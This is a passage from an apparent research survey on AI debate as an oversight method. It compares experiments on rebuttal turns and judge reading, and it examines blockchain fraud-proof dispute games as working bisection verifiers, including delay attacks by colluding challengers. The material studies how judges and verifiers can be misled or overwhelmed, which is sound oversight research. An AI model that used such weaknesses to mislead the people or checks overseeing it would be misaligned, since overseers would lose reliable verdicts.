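When a debate goes from two turns to three, the judge reads more words and may see new evidence. The first debater also gets the last word, and the debaters do more computing. Any of these could change the verdict.

The experiments control for some of these differences. Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal used together. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, so the extra computing alone doesn't explain its advantage there. On the formal proofs, more thinking worked better than debate. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant to match the computing used to write answers, but this didn't close the gap with debate on the programming problems. Neither control holds constant the amount of text the judge reads.

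The effect of having the last word is harder to separate from the effect of the number of turns. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time and repeated each debate with the order of the arguments swapped, because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. In the three-turn format that Kenton and colleagues used, the extra turn always goes to Alice, who wrote the solution. Some of the benefit of that turn may come from Alice speaking last, which helps when Bob's objections are often false.

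A cleaner test would keep the total number of words constant. Each debater could write one 300-word speech in some debates and three 100-word speeches in others, with the same evidence and judges. If the three short speeches worked better, the benefit would have to come from the chance to respond. None of the three studies that add or remove rebuttals makes this comparison.

The studies also measure different things. Elasky and colleagues ask whether the judge's verdict on a given solution is right, while Kenton and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment mainly ask whether the judge's verdicts lead to better solutions. A rebuttal that rarely changes a verdict could still be useful in training, since a proposer who expects criticism might write a clearer solution. Elasky and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion about rebuttals to their effect on verdicts.

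### Models that exchange answers

In another line of research also called "debate", several models read each other's answers and revise their own. Usually the majority answer wins, and no judge decides between two opposed sides. More rounds therefore give the models more time to agree, rather than giving a judge more arguments.

The first few rounds help most. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) tests models that translate written problems into mathematical optimization problems. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 79.3% after a single round. Further rounds helped on a harder benchmark but sometimes reduced accuracy on easier ones. The paper suggests adapting the number of rounds to the problem. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), with three models and 50 science questions, accuracy mostly stopped improving after four rounds.

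*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation. Even if criticism keeps pushing each model towards the right answer, the improvement grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from four rounds to eight adds about as much as going from two to four. The models also see increasingly similar conversations and start making the same mistakes, which makes a majority vote less useful. This second effect has no direct equivalent in a debate with one judge and two debaters who are rewarded for disagreeing. These studies are therefore weak evidence about how many turns a judge needs.

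### The untested prediction about reading

The theory of debate query complexity predicts that a judge needs to read only on the order of log *n* bits. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open question whether debates between real language models show this pattern. The experiments with written debates described here don't answer it, because they give the judge the whole transcript and don't vary the input length to measure how much more the judge has to read. The 2026 rewinding tests did count queries as the computation grew, but they used only one prover.

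The MNIST game comes closest, since the judge sees only six of an image's 784 pixels. But the judge also learns each pixel's position, which takes about ten bits to write down, so six pixels amount to at least 60 bits. All the images are the same size, so the results can't show whether the amount the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the input size. The judge is also wrong about 11% of the time, while the theorem requires a correct verdict on every valid transcript.

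A proper test would use inputs of very different lengths, let the judge open only the places a debater points to, and measure how much the judge has to read to reach a fixed accuracy. If the theory carries over, the judge should have to read roughly twice as much for a million-bit input as for a thousand-bit input on tasks of similar difficulty.

The setup in Elasky and colleagues' study would be a convenient starting point, because a solution followed by one critique already resembles cross-examination. An experiment could show the judge only the step the critic disputes and the values that step depends on. The critic would have to be reliable, since the theorem assumes that an honest debater finds any error. In the study's tests, the critics erred mostly by failing to object to wrong solutions, and a judge who reads only what the critic points to would miss those errors too.

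## Dispute games in use on blockchains

Some blockchains already use a judge that checks only the step in dispute. The judge is a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, and the debaters are computers that report different results for the same calculation. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the three leading systems that use these dispute games, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured over $30 billion in February 2025.

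All three are optimistic rollups. Computing on Ethereum is expensive because every full node repeats the work. A rollup processes transactions elsewhere and posts the claimed result to a contract on Ethereum, with a deposit. The contract accepts the result after a waiting period unless someone challenges it. Users who want to move money from the rollup back to Ethereum have to wait until the contract accepts the result.

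### Why one honest participant is enough

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) described an earlier design called Truebit, which combines financial incentives with a "verification game" for settling disagreements.

These games use bisection, as in refereed delegation, so one honest participant can defeat any number of liars. But the contract accepts any claim that nobody disputes, so at least one honest participant has to run the whole computation, notice any error, pay the deposits and get its moves onto Ethereum in time.

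The waiting periods are long mainly because of the last requirement. An attacker with enough influence over Ethereum could keep an honest party's moves out of its blocks for a while. Arbitrum allows about seven days, which is Vitalik Buterin's estimate of how long such censorship could last before the Ethereum community intervened.

### One dispute on Optimism

Optimism's *Fault proofs reference* lists a standard maximum depth of 73 for its dispute game. If Bob disputes Alice's correct result to delay withdrawals, the two take turns posting hashes of the system's state at different points in the computation. Each player answers with a hash for an earlier point if they think the other's last hash is wrong, or for a later point if they think it is right. Because each answer also proposes the next midpoint, the dispute takes 73 moves, about half as many as if one player proposed every midpoint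 and the other only chose which half to examine next.

| Stage | Moves | What is left in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Alice posts her result | 1 | up to about a billion blocks of transactions |
| Moves 1–30 | 30 | one block |
| Moves 31–73 | 43 | one machine instruction |
| The contract runs the instruction | 1 | nothing |

Bob makes the odd-numbered moves, including the last. Alice then has the contract run the disputed instruction, which shows that Bob's final hash is wrong. If Alice had lied at the start and Bob had been honest, his final hash would be correct, so she couldn't refute it and it would stand once her time ran out.

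Each side has a 3.5-day clock that runs only during its own turns. If Alice takes an hour for each of her 36 moves, she uses 1.5 days. The contract can't settle the game until Bob's clock has run out, because he could still raise other objections. The game therefore takes about five days, even if Bob plays quickly.

The system then waits another 3.5 days before it treats the result as final. During this time, a guardian can cancel a game that went wrong because of a system failure, according to the specification published by Base, which uses Optimism's software. Users wait about 8.5 days in total, compared with seven if nobody disputes the claim. If censorship uses up Alice's clock too, the total wait is 10.5 days.

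It can be even longer, because a player whose clock has nearly run out gets at least three hours for the next move. If Bob uses up his clock on his first move and then takes three hours for each of his other 36 moves, he adds 4.5 days.

Every move also requires a deposit, which rises from 0.08 ETH (Ethereum's currency) at the top to 60 ETH at the bottom. In a full game, Alice's side deposits about 330 ETH and Bob's about 361. Alice's side gets its deposits back and receives Bob's, but it has to raise the 330 ETH first. Other people can make moves on her side, so she doesn't have to fund every deposit herself.

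The guarantee doesn't cover every chain that uses this software. By default, new chains start with a restricted version in which only a designated proposer and a designated challenger can make moves, so an honest outsider who notices a false claim can't dispute it.

### Arbitrum's version

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the protocol that replaced Arbitrum's original one. The settings in the table come from Optimism's reference and Arbitrum's technical guide, *BoLD*, and the waiting times are calculated from those settings.

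| | Optimism's standard settings | BoLD on Arbitrum One |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | 73 | 68 |
| Parts per split | 2 | 2 |
| Levels of detail | blocks, instructions | blocks, groups of 2²³ instructions, single instructions |
| Time allowed | 3.5 days per side | challenge period of 6.4 days |
| Wait without a dispute | 7 days | 6.4 days |
| Longest wait with a dispute | 10.5 days, plus clock extensions | 12.8 days, plus a grace period of 2 days |
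| Deposits | 0.08 to 60 ETH per move | 3,600 ETH to post results, then 555 and 79 ETH at the lower levels |

The depth of 68 comes from up to 2²⁶ blocks, 2¹⁹ groups of instructions per block and 2²³ instructions per group. Arbitrum's page on the economics of disputes gives a maximum of 2⁶⁹ steps, but these three numbers multiply to 2⁶⁸. In BoLD each side splits its own claim, so a full dispute takes up to 68 splits per side. The grace period lets a security council intervene, according to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*.

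### Fewer rounds or shorter messages

Arbitrum's original protocol reduced the number of rounds by splitting the disputed computation into more than two parts at a time. The parties also swapped roles after each split, which halved it again.

Both current systems split claims in two. Wider splits would save little time, because most of the waiting period allows for censorship. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that an honest party needs several hours to make all its moves in Arbitrum's original game, and they allow about a week for censorship. If the moves take eight hours, halving their number would save four hours out of a wait of up to two weeks.

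A dispute can also take a single round if the contract reruns everything in dispute. Delphi Research's *A Look At Dispute Resolution Protocols in Optimistic Rollups* notes that Optimism started with a single-round method. But if the contract had to check whole blocks, Ethereum's capacity would limit the rollup's capacity.

Some newer designs replace most of the moves with a cryptographic proof. In a game described by Succinct, a company that makes proof software, a challenge sets a deadline for someone to prove the claim. A newer specification from Base also has the proposer supply a proof at the start, made either cryptographically or by secure hardware. These designs need few rounds and short messages, but producing the proof takes extra work.

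As in refereed delegation, hashes keep the messages short in all these games. BoLD also has each party commit to the state after every step, using one hash for the whole history. This hash is short, but computing it can take a lot of work. A single block can contain up to 2⁴² instructions, and a 32-byte hash for each would take up about 141 terabytes in total.

BoLD therefore uses three levels of detail. The parties first commit to the state after each block, then after each group of instructions within the disputed block, and finally after each instruction within the disputed group. This takes at most about 76 million hashes, or 2.4 gigabytes, but the parties must make new commitments and deposits at each level. *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, reduced the number of levels from four to three, which cut the deposits needed to defend against one challenge from 1,110 ETH to 634 ETH.

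### Many challengers at once

In Arbitrum's original protocol, each party could play only one opponent at a time. An attacker could enter many accomplices. Most would back the correct result, then deliberately lose to the one who didn't, as slowly as possible. With *N* attackers, this delayed the outcome by about 2*N* challenge periods, so ten attackers could cause a 20-week delay if each period lasted a week. Arbitrum therefore let only approved parties take part.

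The attack worked because a party committed only to the final state, so it could back the correct result and still lose by posting false midpoints. In BoLD, a commitment to the correct history has only one valid split. Anyone can continue a correct claim that someone else posted, so an accomplice can't lose it on purpose.

BoLD also limits the total time by giving each claim a timer, which runs until someone posts a rival claim. After a claim is split in two, its total is its own time plus the smaller of the totals for its two halves. A false claim has a false half, and the honest side can challenge that half immediately to stop its timer. The correct claim gains time whenever the other side delays, and it wins when its total reaches one challenge period. All disputes run in parallel, so they end within two challenge periods however many attackers there are.

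The drawback is that the honest side may have to pay transaction fees in proportion to the number of false claims. Arbitrum chose its deposits so that attackers would have to spend $6.46 for every $1 spent on defence, even with high transaction fees. A ratio of 1,000 to one would have required an initial deposit of about a million ETH.

Cartesi, another rollup system, uses an elimination tournament instead. Each stage removes half the claims, so the honest side's fees grow only with the logarithm of the number of false claims, but the stages run one after another. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that, with one-week challenge periods and no censorship, eliminating eight false claims would take four weeks, compared with one week for BoLD.

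Adding levels of detail makes the tournament much slower, because each match can contain another tournament. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that the delay could reach 16 weeks with two levels and eight false claims. However, they work on a competing system and had to fill in details missing from the original Cartesi paper.

Cartesi has since designed a faster version. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* estimates that it needs two to five challenge periods for any realistic number of attackers. In *BATTLE for Bitcoin*, Lerner and Futoransky (2025) adapt a tournament to connections between Bitcoin and other chains. The honest party reuses its rewards from earlier matches, so the money it needs at the start doesn't grow with the number of challengers.

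### The record in production

The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (2024) reported that Optimism launched its fault proof system on its main network in June 2024. According to *AIP*, Arbitrum could switch to BoLD on or after 12 February 2025.

The technical documentation for the two systems doesn't include the number of disputes on the main networks or how many reached the final step. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* replays real moves from a test network. Alvarez and colleagues write that in a typical run, nobody challenges a correct claim.

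If disputes are rare, the deposits may be deterring cheats as intended, but the code has also had little testing against real attackers. Reviewers have found serious errors in it. Code4rena's 2024 audit of Optimism's game listed five high-risk flaws, one of which passed the wrong block number to the program and left honest claims open to challenge. *Vulnerability disclosure*, from Optimism's governance forum, describes a bug in how the final stage of the game gets its data.

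Hacken's *Real-World OP Fault-Proof Vulnerabilities & Fixes* covers five bugs found in 2024 and early 2025, none of which attackers exploited. In April 2026, Optimism also released a required update with security fixes for the program that the honest player uses to watch for false claims and dispute them. The proof that an honest player wins assumes that all this code is correct, so it makes sense to let people cancel a game.

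People also have less reason to check claims when disputes are rare. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) points out that when cheating seems unlikely, it is cheaper to assume that someone else has verified a claim than to verify it. If everyone assumes this, nobody will dispute a false claim.

Truebit's solution was to insert wrong results at random and reward the people who found them. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes choosing several parties and requiring an answer from each. Each must also submit a hash of its intermediate states combined with its own secret, as evidence that it did the work itself.

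BoLD doesn't pay validators to check. Arbitrum cites research which found that, without such payments, there is no equilibrium in which validators always check. Arbitrum suggests that future versions could include "attention challenges" that reward validators for checking. Users with money on the rollup already have a reason to check, but each can hope that someone else will.

BoLD also sends the losers' deposits to Arbitrum's treasury rather than to the winners. A large reward could encourage people to stage disputes with themselves, or encourage honest parties to compete needlessly. Optimism does pay the winners, which gives people more reason to watch for false claims.

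### When the last step needs human judgment

In these games, the program and its input determine every state exactly. An honest player can rerun the program, compare hashes and find the first difference, so a liar can't hide an error by making the computation complicated. The final step needs no judgment because the contract only runs one instruction. The games show that strangers can use bisection on very long computations when money is at stake. They don't test whether a person would judge the last step correctly or whether honest debaters would agree on every step before it.

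*opML* (2024) applies the same kind of bisection to machine learning programs. If a model reads a contract and outputs "fair", the game can show that the model produced that output for that text, but not that the contract is fair. Two honest players will agree on the output even if both think the contract is unfair.
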